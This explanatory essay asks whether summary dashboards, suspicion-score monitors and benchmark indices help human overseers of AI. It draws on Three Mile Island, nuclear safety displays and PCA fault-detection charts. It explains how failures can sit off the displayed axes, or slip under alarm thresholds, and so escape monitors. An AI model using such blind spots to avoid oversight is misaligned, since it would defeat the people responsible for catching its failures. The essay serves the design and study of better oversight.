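# Whether low-dimensional monitoring displays help or mislead human overseers of AI

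## What a low-dimensional display shows and what it leaves out

A low-dimensional display shows a system with many varying quantities as a few numbers, a two-dimensional map or a short summary. A car engine has hundreds of parts that can overheat, leak or wear out, but the driver watches a temperature gauge and some warning lights on the dashboard. People who run AI systems rely on similar displays, such as a safety score for each model, a chart of flagged conversations, or a paragraph about what a software agent did overnight. These displays help people catch failures they would never find in the raw records. They can also omit a failure or show it where nobody notices, leaving the people watching more confident than they should be. Engineers and doctors faced this problem in control rooms and operating theatres decades before people began overseeing language models.

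### Watching a machine that runs itself

Engineers call it supervisory control when a person watches an automated process and intervenes if necessary. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, strictly defined it as a computer running the control loop by itself while one or more people give it instructions from time to time and continually receive information from it. At many water utilities, for example, software opens and closes the valves while an operator watches the whole plant and changes a setting when something looks wrong. Most of what the operator knows about the plant comes through the display.

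*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. One of its examples is a hospital tool that reads CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The overseers include a senior radiologist who audits the tool's diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether its performance drifts over time. The radiologist can open a single scan, but the safety officer is assessing thousands at once. Gaube and colleagues note that this kind of oversight often relies on aggregate data gathered over days or weeks.

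Overseers need aggregates because automated systems produce far more than they have the time and attention to review. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens, or word fragments, while taking one set of tests. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need almost seven years of full-time work to read it all. The firm's headline result for the same tests is a single number, 65.

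### Projections and off-axis failures

A projection is the rule that turns the full state of a system into what a display shows. In geometry, a shadow is a projection of a solid object. A ball and a can of the same width can cast the same round shadow if the can is lit from one end. Similarly, many different system states can give the same reading on a display. Each direction of variation that a display reports is an axis, so a thermometer has one axis and a map has two.

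Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on three safety tests: refusing dangerous requests, protecting private data, and staying within the permissions a user has granted. The company requires at least 80 on every test. Model A scores 90, 90 and 90, and Model B scores 100, 100 and 70. The company's dashboard shows only the average, which is 90 for both, so nobody can tell from it that Model B fails the requirement while Model A meets it.

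The display computes (a + b + c) / 3. Moving from Model A's scores to Model B's adds 10, 10 and −20, which sum to zero, so the reading stays the same. Any other change that sums to zero also leaves it unchanged. The three scores can vary in three independent directions, two of which don't affect the average. More generally, if a display shows k numbers, each a weighted sum of n underlying quantities, the system can change in at least n − k independent directions without changing any reading. For three numbers that summarise three hundred quantities, that makes at least 297 directions.

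Model B's weak score is an off-axis failure, meaning one that changes the system but barely moves any displayed reading. The residual is the part of an observation that the displayed axes do not account for. Here it is +10, +10 and −20 for Model B and zero throughout for Model A, so a second gauge showing the size of the residual would separate the two models. Chemical engineers have long used such gauges.

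The company could also change the projection, but any choice means deciding which differences between models matter. If the dashboard showed each model's lowest score, it would show 90 for Model A and 70 for Model B. It would also show 70 for a model with scores of 70, 70 and 70, even though that model is much worse than Model B.

Some AI tests give no credit for a task unless the model meets a minimum requirement. AutomationBench-AA gives models office tasks in simulated business software. In the version Artificial Analysis runs, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks any guardrail, however much of the task it completed. The firm also reports two figures for GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents: the share of attempts that met every criterion, and the average share of criteria met. An answer that meets 19 of 20 criteria counts as zero towards the first figure and 95 percent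 towards the second.

An overseer who approves Model B after seeing its score of 90 has received false reassurance, because the display made them confident that all was well when something was wrong. This can be worse than having no dashboard, because someone without one at least knows that nobody has checked. Gaube and colleagues describe a related danger, an "illusion of human control", which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

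### When the failure is on the screen

Suppose the company replaces the average with a table of all three scores for each of its 200 models. Model B's score of 70 now appears in row 143. An overseer with only ten minutes may never reach that row, or may see the 70 and think it is a decent score.

The overseer misses the failure with either display, but for different reasons. Averaging removed the failure from the dashboard, so no amount of training or diligence would have helped the overseer find it there. The table did show the failure, but the overseer either did not look or misread it. Whether that happens depends on the person and the task, including how much time there is, what else needs attention, and what the overseer knows about the floor. Gaube and colleagues make much the same division in their framework, where success in catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are,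 on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work.

One way to tell the two causes apart after an incident is to give the same display to an expert, with no time limit and a warning that something may be wrong. If the expert can't find the failure either, the projection needs to change. If the expert finds it quickly, the problem is probably the overseer's workload, training or instructions. The distinction matters because fixing one cause can make the other worse. Replacing 200 averages with 600 separate scores made Model B's failure visible, but it also gave the overseer three times as many numbers to read.

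People can miss failures that a display would have let them find because they check the automated system too little, a habit researchers call automation complacency. Psychologists have found in laboratory experiments that it usually develops after the system has worked reliably for a while.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation or cue instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. One example is a radiologist who clears a CT scan without examining the image because the software highlighted nothing.

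### Misses and false alarms

Besides showing readings, many displays flag cases for a person to examine. Two rates describe how well they do this. The miss rate is the share of real failures the display doesn't flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases it does flag. Papers on AI monitors call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate.

Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 20 went wrong and 980 were fine. A monitor gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the overseer examines every run above a chosen threshold. The results might look like this:

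| Threshold | Failures flagged (of 20) | Miss rate | Normal runs flagged (of 980) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 1% |
| 60 | 16 | 20% | 98 | 10% |
| 40 | 19 | 5% | 294 | 30% |

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more harmless runs, because some harmless runs look odder than some bad ones and score higher. With the same monitor, the overseer can reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other. A monitor that separates good runs from bad ones more cleanly can reduce both.

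A lower miss rate takes more of the overseer's time. If each flagged run takes ten minutes to examine, the overseer needs a little over three hours at a threshold of 80 and 52 hours at a threshold of 40. The share of flagged runs that are real failures also falls, from half to about one in sixteen. An overseer who has just opened fifteen harmless runs has some reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too.

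If a type of failure is fully off-axis, its suspicion scores have the same distribution as those of normal runs, so every threshold flags the same share of both. To catch 80 percent of those failures, an overseer would also have to examine 80 percent of the normal runs.

### A composite index and a rate of guessing

The best-known single-number measures in AI are composite scores that rank models. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

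The firm separately reports how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question, which it calls the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying test, which is designed to measure both factual recall and the recognition of gaps in knowledge. A model can decline to answer, and the rate is its wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly. The table below shows both measures. The guessing rates are for each model at its top effort setting and come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for the other models.

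| Model | Intelligence Index | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 4% |

Nobody could work out the right-hand column from the one beside it. The index includes guessing but gives it little weight. Artificial Analysis gives the knowledge test 15 percent of the index, with 10 percent for correct answers and 5 percent for not guessing. The 48-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore worth only 2.4 points on the index, and a model that went from never guessing to always guessing would lose five points.

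The same gap is large for someone who relies on the answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, so it did not answer 420 of every 1,000 correctly. At its guessing rate of 11 percent, it gives wrong answers to about 46 of those 420. A model with the same accuracy and a guessing rate of 59 percent would give about 248 wrong answers.

A weight of 5 percent may be reasonable for a general measure of capability, and the firm warns that the index may not apply directly to every use. The danger is that readers will treat the index as a measure of reliability. The guessing rate is available separately, so in this case whether readers notice the failure depends largely on whether they look beyond the headline number.

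The net score on an individual test can also hide differences between models. On this test, it adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and counts refusals as zero. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 46 in October 2026, but their answers differed much more than their scores. Argon answered about 48 percent of the questions correctly and only 2 percent wrongly, and declined most of the rest. Opus 5.5 got about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong, based on its net score and guessing rate.

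A projection can also change while people are using it. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, it added two tests, removed three and upgraded three others. The firm also reports how far the best open-weights model, meaning one that others can download and run, trails the overall leader. That gap was 3 points under the previous version and 12 under version 5, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weights model although its developer had not yet released the weights. Anyone tracking the gap would have seen it quadruple on 27 October 2026, the day the firm changed the tests.

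## Nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania reduced the flow of cooling water to a reactor that was running short of it. The two instruments they relied on most were working, but the operators drew conclusions that the readings didn't support. After the accident, US regulators required every nuclear plant to install a low-dimensional display of its safety status, and researchers began testing display designs on reactor operators.

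### Two accurate readings

In a reactor of this type, the core heats water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. Operators control the pressure using a tank called the pressuriser, which connects to the loop and holds water with steam above it. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high. On 28 March the pumps that feed the steam generators stopped, the loop heated up, and the relief valve opened as it should. When the pressure came down, the valve stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

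A lamp in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the relief valve a signal to close, but the operators concluded that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission, the official inquiry into the accident, the plant had added the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The lamp indicated the valve's position correctly as long as the valve responded to its signals, but it could not reveal a stuck valve, the fault that had prompted its installation. A log entry showing that an AI agent issued a command to delete a file has the same limitation, because the file may still be there.

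The second reading was the water level in the pressuriser. In normal operation the rest of the loop is full, so a high level in the pressuriser means the plant has plenty of coolant. That stopped being true when the leak lowered the pressure and water elsewhere in the loop began to boil. Suppose the pressuriser holds 10 tonnes of water. If steam forming elsewhere in the loop pushes in another 15 tonnes while 10 tonnes escape through the valve, the pressuriser ends up with 15 tonnes. Its level has risen by half, although the plant has lost 10 tonnes of coolant.

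The gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressuriser, but the operators used it to judge how much water was in the whole system. Their training had also taught them to fear a completely full pressuriser, which leaves no steam cushion to control the pressure. When the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water no longer covered much of the core, which overheated. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

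Other instruments showed that something was wrong. Pressure in the loop was falling while the pressuriser level rose, which fits a leak at the top of the pressuriser much better than too much water. According to BTW Media, a technology news outlet, the pipe that drained the relief valve was unusually hot, radiation was rising in the containment building, and water was collecting in its sump. No single display combined these readings. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

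Engineers already knew that the level could rise while the pressure fell. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had also interfered with the emergency pumps as the level rose. Little harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and someone shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the problem more than a year before Three Mile Island and sent the analysis to the manufacturer and the regulator. Neither passed a warning on to the plants.

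The lamp could not show that the valve was stuck, but an operator who read the pressure and pressuriser level together, and knew what the combination meant, could have recognised the loss of coolant.

### A few critical variables on one screen

In November 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, approved a plan to put a safety parameter display system in every nuclear plant. The system gathers a small set of critical readings in one place so that operators can quickly judge in an emergency whether the plant is safe. The readings cover five functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping the coolant system intact, controlling radioactivity, and keeping the containment building intact.

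This addressed the scattered instruments and the flood of alarms, but it did not guarantee that the numbers on the new screen were right. In 1985 NRC staff visited six plants to check the systems, and the NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System Malfunctions* (1986) describes what they found. Five of the plants had declared their systems operational, but two of those five systems were not working. Someone at one of the six plants said that the plant's system had never run for 24 hours without a failure.

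At half the plants, NRC staff found invalid data and alarms that could mislead users. In most cases the plant had changed and nobody had updated the display's software to match. For example, engineers would change an alarm threshold in the plant but not in the display system. The NRC considered this most serious where the same data also fed the emergency centres outside the control room. People there would have had less chance to notice that the screen disagreed with the main instruments.

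Some operators told the survey team that they did not trust the display and would not use it under any circumstances. The NRC thought these operators were justified where the data were bad. An operator who ignores a faulty display avoids false reassurance, but the plant then gains nothing from having installed it. At three plants, the staff could not identify anyone whose job was to use the display in an emergency. At another, people outside the control room routinely changed or interrupted the operators' display without telling them.

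Wider reviews found these problems were common. The NRC's *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2* (1989) says that staff had evaluated the systems at 57 reactor units and that a large percentage fell short of the requirements. It lists 12 units with fully satisfactory systems, including those at Hatch and Susquehanna, two of the plants in the 1985 survey. The agency asked most of the others to certify that their systems complied or commit to fixing them. After receiving the replies, the NRC reopened the question at 18 units it had previously counted as finished.

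*Safety parameter display systems*, a ten-year review by an NRC employee in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that about 70 percent of the systems that utilities had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement. It also reports that the audits found no serious safety concerns. An audit can show that a display is inaccurate, unreliable or poorly documented, but finding out whether a good display helps an operator requires an experiment.

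### Joining readings into a shape

One popular design for the new screens drew several readings as a single shape. With nine readings, for example, the display is a wheel with nine spokes, and a dot on each spoke marks the current value of one reading. Lines joining the dots form a nine-sided polygon. The designer scales the spokes so that the polygon is regular when every reading is normal, and a reading that drifts up or down distorts it. Psychologists call this an object display, because the viewer can take in one object instead of reading nine separate gauges.

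*An Empirical Examination of Evaluation Methods for Computer Generated Displays* (Petersen, Smith and colleagues, 1982) compared a polygon of this kind, which it called a star, with a set of bars and a set of nine meters. All three displays showed the same readings, recorded during deliberately induced faults at a test reactor in Idaho. Each also printed the values as numbers, which turned yellow or red outside the normal range.

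The first experiment tested how quickly people could tell that something was wrong. Five reactor operators and five engineers saw each display briefly and reported whether any reading was abnormal. Exposures started at 5 milliseconds and grew longer until the person made no mistakes in 81 consecutive trials. Averaged over exposures of up to 75 milliseconds, people were right about 97 percent of the time with the star and 89 percent with the meters. The operators did no better than the engineers. In a second experiment, with 18 operators, performance was again best with the star, this time by a statistically significant margin over both alternatives.

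The researchers then showed each display for three-quarters of a second and asked the operators instead to mark where every abnormal reading was. This time the meters gave the best results, and the star lost its advantage. A plausible explanation is that each meter has a fixed place, whereas a distorted polygon is easy to notice but the viewer still has to work out which corners have moved and which readings they stand for.

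In the last experiment, the operators heard the name of one reading and reported its status as fast as they could. Their performance did not differ significantly between the three displays. A pilot study with people who knew the displays less well had found a difference, so practice may have removed it. Petersen and colleagues concluded that no single experiment is enough to judge a display, because the ranking depends on the task.

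These tests have some limits as evidence about shapes. Colour marked the abnormal readings in all three displays, so the operators did not have to rely on the polygon's outline. Operators also have more than a fiftieth of a second to assess a real reactor. Other researchers trained 20 people to identify a system's state from either a polygon or plain digits, then cut the time they had to respond. How well people coped with the time pressure depended on the display and on how ambiguous the system's state was.

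The polygon's shape also depends on what the designer counts as normal. In the Idaho displays, some of the normal values changed with the reactor's power, since a reactor needs more feedwater at full power than at half power. But the ranges were set for steady operation, so even a slow, routine increase in power could temporarily push a reading out of its range and distort the polygon when nothing was wrong.

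### When an extra display made things worse

*Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays* (Blackman and Gilmore, 1984) tested how operators responded to faults, whereas the flash tests measured what people could see. Twenty current or former operators of the Idaho test reactor, with about nine years' experience on average, each tried to bring a simulated plant under control after six different faults. The faults included a burst tube in a steam generator, a loss of feedwater and a relief valve stuck open on the steam side of the plant.

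Every operator ran the plant from a touch-screen control panel. One group had only the panel, and the other four also had a second screen showing a safety display: the star, the bars, the meters, or a map that plotted pressure against temperature. Two examiners who licensed reactor operators classified each action. A correct step from the written procedure scored 3 points, a harmful step outside the procedure scored minus 3, and other steps scored in between. The score for each fault was the sum of these points.

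| What the operator had | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel only | 94 | 70 |
| Panel and bars | 70 | 46 |
| Panel and meters | 48 | 75 |
| Panel and pressure-temperature map | 42 | 23 |
| Panel and star | 40 | 28 |

The group with no safety display did best, and the gap between it and the other four groups combined was statistically significant. The group using the star display did worst, although that display had produced the best results in the detection tests. Blackman and Gilmore thought the most likely reason was that operators had to divide their attention between two screens. They suggested that a safety display might suit a shift supervisor, who watches the plant but doesn't operate the controls, better than the person at the panel.

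The result is a reason not to assume that another view of the same system must help, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The 20 operators were split into five groups, so each average covers only about four people, and their scores varied enormously. Because the points were added up, an operator who took many small correct steps could outscore one who solved the problem in a few. The examiners also gave each performance an overall mark out of 100. The groups ranked in the same order on those marks, but the differences were not significant.

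Measurements of the plant itself were mixed. During the relief valve fault, reactor power strayed less when operators had only the panel. After a main steam valve closed, operators with the pressure-temperature map kept the temperature of the water leaving the reactor within limits slightly more of the time than those with the other safety displays. Most other comparisons showed no clear difference.

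The experiment's control panel was also unlike anything in a real control room of the time. It put all the controls and readings needed for the six faults on one well-organised screen, so it was already a kind of safety display. Operators who had to walk between large panels full of dials might have benefited much more from a summary, and Blackman and Gilmore warned against applying the result directly to real plants. Nuclear researchers have since found signs of a similar drawback when an overview screen's conventions, such as its colour codes, differ from those in the rest of the control room.

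### Showing the relations between readings

A polygon shows whether each reading is near its normal value. At Three Mile Island, the more telling sign was that two readings were not related as the operators assumed. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen drew on research at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark to propose ecological interface design, a way of designing displays around such relations. The designer works out the constraints that govern the system, such as the conservation of mass and energy, then draws them so that an operator can see when one no longer holds. This is meant to help with faults that nobody anticipated, because a new kind of leak breaks the same physical balance as a familiar one.

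Vicente and his colleagues tested the idea on DURESS, a simulated plant in which pumps and valves send water to two heated reservoirs. The operator has to deliver water from each reservoir at a set temperature and rate. If 8 litres flow into a reservoir every second and 5 flow out, the volume should grow by 3 litres a second. If it grows by only 1, either 2 litres a second are being lost or a sensor is wrong. Each of the three readings may be well within its normal range, so a display that checks them one at a time would show no problem.

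The ecological version of the DURESS display draws the inflow above the reservoir and the outflow below it, with a line joining the two. The line's slope shows how fast the level should be rising or falling, and the operator can compare this with how the level is actually changing. In the example, the missing 2 litres a second are a residual, which the operator can see as a mismatch between the slope and the change in level.

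In the longest DURESS experiment, Vicente and two colleagues at the University of Toronto had six people run the simulation on weekdays for six months. Three used a display of the components and targets, and the other three used one that also showed the mass and energy balances. The two groups took about the same time on average on routine runs, but the group without the balances was less consistent. When the experimenters introduced faults, the group with the balances diagnosed them more accurately.

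The groups had only three people each, and the benefit seemed to depend on how people used the display. Those who thought about why the picture changed developed a good understanding of the plant, while those who only learned to react to the shapes could end up with a shallow one. Researchers later reproduced many of the laboratory findings in a petrochemical setting, but several early tests of ecological displays for power plants used university students, who may behave differently from professional operators.

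### What happens when sensors are missing or wrong

The main objection to ecological displays is that they need a lot of reliable data. A display can draw a balance only if it has every quantity in that balance, and real plants do not measure everything. Software can often calculate a missing quantity from the others, but this can destroy the information the operator needs.

If the leaking reservoir in the earlier example has no outflow sensor, the software works out the outflow by subtracting the growth in volume from the inflow, which gives 8 − 1 = 7 litres a second. The real outflow is 5, and the other 2 are leaking onto the floor. The display shows 8 in, 7 out and a growth of 1, which balances. The figures will balance however large the leak is, because the calculation assumes there is no leak. An operator who has learned to trust the balance would have more reason to feel confident than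 someone looking at three unconnected gauges.

Reising (1999) studied this problem in a doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, supervised by the engineering psychologist Penelope Sanderson at the University of Illinois. Reising and Sanderson later compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Some participants had data from a full set of sensors, and others had only the minimum set needed to calculate the remaining values.

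People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set of sensors. With the minimum set, their performance fell further on the ecological display than on the conventional diagram. It was then slightly worse on the ecological display, although the difference was not statistically significant. The ecological display's advantage therefore depended on having enough independent measurements to check the relations it showed.

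A faulty sensor causes a different problem. If the level sensor in the example sticks, the display shows 8 litres a second coming in, 5 going out and no change in volume. A leak of 3 litres a second would produce the same readings. The operator can see that something is wrong but can't tell from this balance alone whether the reservoir or the sensor needs repair, though a second level sensor would show which.

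Defenders of ecological design reply that conventional displays depend on sensors too. A stuck gauge on an ordinary panel can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing on the panel conflicts with it. A display of the balances would show a conflict, which at least gives the operator a reason to investigate, as long as each quantity has its own sensor. They also suggest showing operators how the parts of the plant, the readings and the balances depend on one another, so that they can trace a suspicious value to its source. *Ecological interface design*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, takes up this idea for air traffic controllers whose displays may contain false sensor data.

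Engineers can also use the analysis behind an ecological display to decide where to put sensors. To show operators whether water is escaping, a plant needs separate measurements of what goes in, what comes out and what remains. At Three Mile Island, that would have meant measuring the coolant in the reactor instead of inferring it from the pressuriser, and fitting a sensor on the relief valve to detect whether it had closed.

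## Statistical charts in chemical plants: measuring what the summary leaves out

To build an ecological display, engineers have to write down how a plant's readings should relate to one another. A large chemical plant may have hundreds of sensors, and many of the relations between their readings depend on things that are hard to put into equations, such as the age of a catalyst or interactions among dozens of automatic controllers. Since the early 1990s, process engineers have also used software that learns these relations from records of normal operation. The software reduces each new set of readings to two numbers, one measuring how far the readings have moved in the directions they usually vary and the other measuring how far they depart from the learned relations.

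### Two numbers for hundreds of sensors

The method works because the sensor readings in a plant are largely redundant. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, point out that only a few underlying events drive a process at any time, and that the many measurements reflect those events. If the steam supply weakens, dozens of temperatures, pressures and flows shift together.

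Principal component analysis (PCA), which AI researchers also apply to the activations of language models, finds these shared movements. The engineer first standardises each sensor's readings, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The first axis is the weighted sum of the readings that varies most during normal operation, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The engineer keeps the first few axes and discards the rest.

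Let t₁ be the position of a new set of readings along the first axis, and λ₁ the variance of that position in normal operation. If the engineer keeps k axes, the first of the two numbers, Hotelling's T², is

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_k²/λ_k

Dividing by the variance means that a movement counts for less along an axis where the plant normally moves a lot.

For the second number, the software uses the k positions to calculate what each of the n sensors should have read. The differences between the actual readings x and the calculated readings x̂ are the residual. Q, also known as the squared prediction error, is the sum of their squares:

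Q = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (x_n − x̂_n)²

With three sensors and two retained axes, the normal readings form a flat cloud around a plane. T² measures how far a new reading lies from the centre of the cloud within the plane, and Q is its squared distance from the plane. Operators see each number as a line on a chart with an upper limit. Engineers often set this limit so that about 1 percent of normal readings exceed it.

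MacGregor and Kourti explain that T² works badly with many correlated sensors if it covers all the axes, even though covering them all would in principle make Q unnecessary. The last axes have almost no variance and mostly carry noise, so dividing by their variances turns trivial deviations into alarms.

### An example with two thermometers

Two thermometers in the same tank each average 80°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and their readings have a correlation of 0.95. If x₁ and x₂ are the standardised readings, the first axis is their scaled sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with a variance of 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. The second is their scaled difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with a variance of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The engineer keeps only the first axis, which accounts for 97.5 percent of the total variance, so the summary seems to lose very little.

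One afternoon both thermometers read 84°C, or (2, 2) in standard deviations. The position on the retained axis is 4/√2, and its square is 8, so T² is 8/1.95 = 4.10, below the 99 percent limit of 6.63. That position corresponds to readings of exactly (2, 2), so the residual and Q are both zero. The tank is warm but within its normal range.

The next day one thermometer reads 82°C and the other 78°C, or (1, −1). The two values cancel, so the position on the retained axis is zero and T² = 0, its best possible value. From that position the software predicts that both thermometers read 80°C. The residual is therefore (1, −1), and Q = 1² + (−1)² = 2. Alcala and Qin's *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* gives a formula for the limit on Q. With one discarded axis, the limit is 6.63 times that axis's variance, or about 0.33 here, so Q is about six times its limit.

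| Thermometers | Standardised | T² (limit 6.63) | Q (limit 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84°C and 84°C | (2, 2) | 4.10 | 0 |
| 82°C and 78°C | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| 88°C and 88°C | (4, 4) | 16.41 | 0 |

Checking the thermometers one at a time would not reveal the problem in the second row, because each reading is only one standard deviation from its average. T² also misses the fault, which lies entirely in the direction the engineer discarded because it accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variance. A high percentage of "variance explained" is therefore weak evidence that a display will show failures, since failures need not follow the directions in which the system normally varies.

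The third row shows why Q can't replace T². The thermometers agree perfectly, but the tank is far too hot. In *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000) found both patterns in simulated production of synthetic rubber. A batch whose feed was contaminated from the start exceeded only the limit on the retained axes, while a batch with heavier contamination that began halfway through exceeded both limits.

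When Q is high, T² also loses its meaning, as with the perfect T² in the second row. Westerhuis and colleagues warn that the model is no longer valid for such readings, so operators cannot trust the positions it calculates.

### Twenty-one faults in a simulated plant

Researchers usually compare these methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation of a chemical plant published in 1993. The simulated plant has a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor, stripper and automatic controllers. In *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, Rato and Reis (2013) used 52 of its measurements and control settings. They trained PCA on fault-free data, kept 17 axes and tested T² and Q on 21 faults. Each test ran for 48 simulated hours with a reading every three minutes, and the fault began after eight hours.

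Rato and Reis adjusted the limits until each chart flagged 1 percent of the readings in a separate fault-free run. Without this step, a chart could appear to catch more faults only because its limit was lower. Even at this rate, each chart would give about five false alarms a day.

Both charts caught nine of the faults well (1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 18), missing at most 11 percent of the readings taken while the fault was present. These faults include the complete loss of one feed and a slow drift in the speed of the reaction. The miss rates for the other twelve faults are below. The benchmark does not disclose the causes of four of these twelve.

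| Fault | What goes wrong | T² miss rate | Q miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reactor cooling water changes temperature | 78% | 2% |
| 17 | Undisclosed | 21% | 10% |
| 11 | Reactor cooling water temperature fluctuates | 59% | 36% |
| 20 | Undisclosed | 66% | 58% |
| 21 | A feed valve stays in one position | 64% | 59% |
| 10 | Temperature of feed C fluctuates | 63% | 85% |
| 5 | Condenser cooling water changes temperature | 74% | 78% |
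| 16 | Undisclosed | 83% | 86% |
| 19 | Undisclosed | 89% | 94% |
| 3 | Temperature of feed D changes | 96% | 99% |
| 15 | Condenser cooling valve sticks | 97% | 99% |
| 9 | Temperature of feed D fluctuates | 97% | 99% |

Fault 4 is the clearest case for measuring the residual. When the cooling water changes temperature, a controller adjusts the cooling valve to keep the reactor at its usual temperature. This breaks the learned relation between valve position and reactor temperature, but it doesn't move the plant far along the axes on which it normally varies. Q flagged 98 percent of the readings, and T² flagged only 22 percent.

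T² did better than Q on fault 10, and across all 21 faults the difference between the two charts was not statistically significant. Q has a larger advantage when the fault is in a sensor. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults, each in one of six correlated sensors, and Q detected 78 percent of them while T² detected 26 percent. A broken sensor's readings no longer match those of the sensors it is correlated with, and Q measures that mismatch.

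A chart that misses a fault in most readings can still detect it. On fault 5, T² flagged about a quarter of the readings, the equivalent of ten hours of alarms. But the charts can go back below their limits while the fault is still present, which Rato and Reis call "a false sense of normality". An operator who saw the line return to its usual range could reasonably conclude that the problem had gone away, when the controllers had only compensated for it.

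Comparing each reading with a forecast from earlier readings helps detect many of these faults. Rato and Reis built a method that does this, and it reduced the miss rate from 74 percent to 0.1 percent on fault 5 and from 89 percent to 3 percent on fault 19. The miss rate on faults 3 and 9 was still 98 percent.

So many methods have failed to detect faults 3, 9 and 15 that some researchers leave them out. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) excludes them, citing earlier work which argued that the faults produce no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still widely regard the three as undetectable.

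That description is a little too strong. In *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, Bin Shams, Budman and Duever detected all three faults by adding up small deviations over time, although only after a significant delay. Rato and Reis's forecasting method caught 39 percent of the readings for fault 15. The signal seems faint rather than absent, and a chart that tests each reading separately misses most of it.

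Leaving out the three hardest faults also changes what a benchmark score means. In Rato and Reis's results, the average miss rate for Q is 40 percent over all 21 faults and 30 percent without those three.

### Tracing an alarm back to a sensor

An operator can't tell from an alarm on either chart which of the 52 measurements to look at. For this, engineers use a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides T² or Q among the sensors. A sensor's contribution to Q is usually its squared residual, so the bars add up to Q. The plot is a form of drill-down because it takes the operator from the summary towards the evidence behind it.

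MacGregor and Kourti demonstrate it on a simulated reactor that makes polyethylene, using a close relative of PCA that also takes product quality into account. When deposits began building up in the second section of the reactor, both charts quickly raised an alarm, before laboratory results on the product would have been available. The two tallest bars were for the temperature of the mixture leaving that section and the temperature of the coolant entering its jacket. An operator seeing both could suspect that heat was no longer passing through the wall properly.

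The bars can also point to the wrong sensor. Take three standardised sensors whose readings normally satisfy 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = 0. The third sensor breaks and reads 9, while the other two correctly read 0. PCA with two axes finds the nearest set of readings that satisfies the rule, which is (−2, −2, 8). The residual is (2, 2, 1), so the contributions to Q are 4, 4 and 1, and the broken sensor has the shortest bar.

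Westerhuis and colleagues first reported this effect, which engineers call smearing. The software has no information about which sensor is broken, so it spreads the correction over all of them and gives more of it to those with larger weights in the broken relation. Alcala and Qin proved that the usual contributions can point to a healthy sensor even when only one sensor has failed, however large the error.

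Their alternative is to calculate how much Q would fall if one sensor's reading were replaced by the value that fits best. They proved that when one sensor has a large error, no healthy sensor can score higher than the broken one. In their simulation, when Q had detected a fault, this method identified the right sensor 91 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the usual plot.

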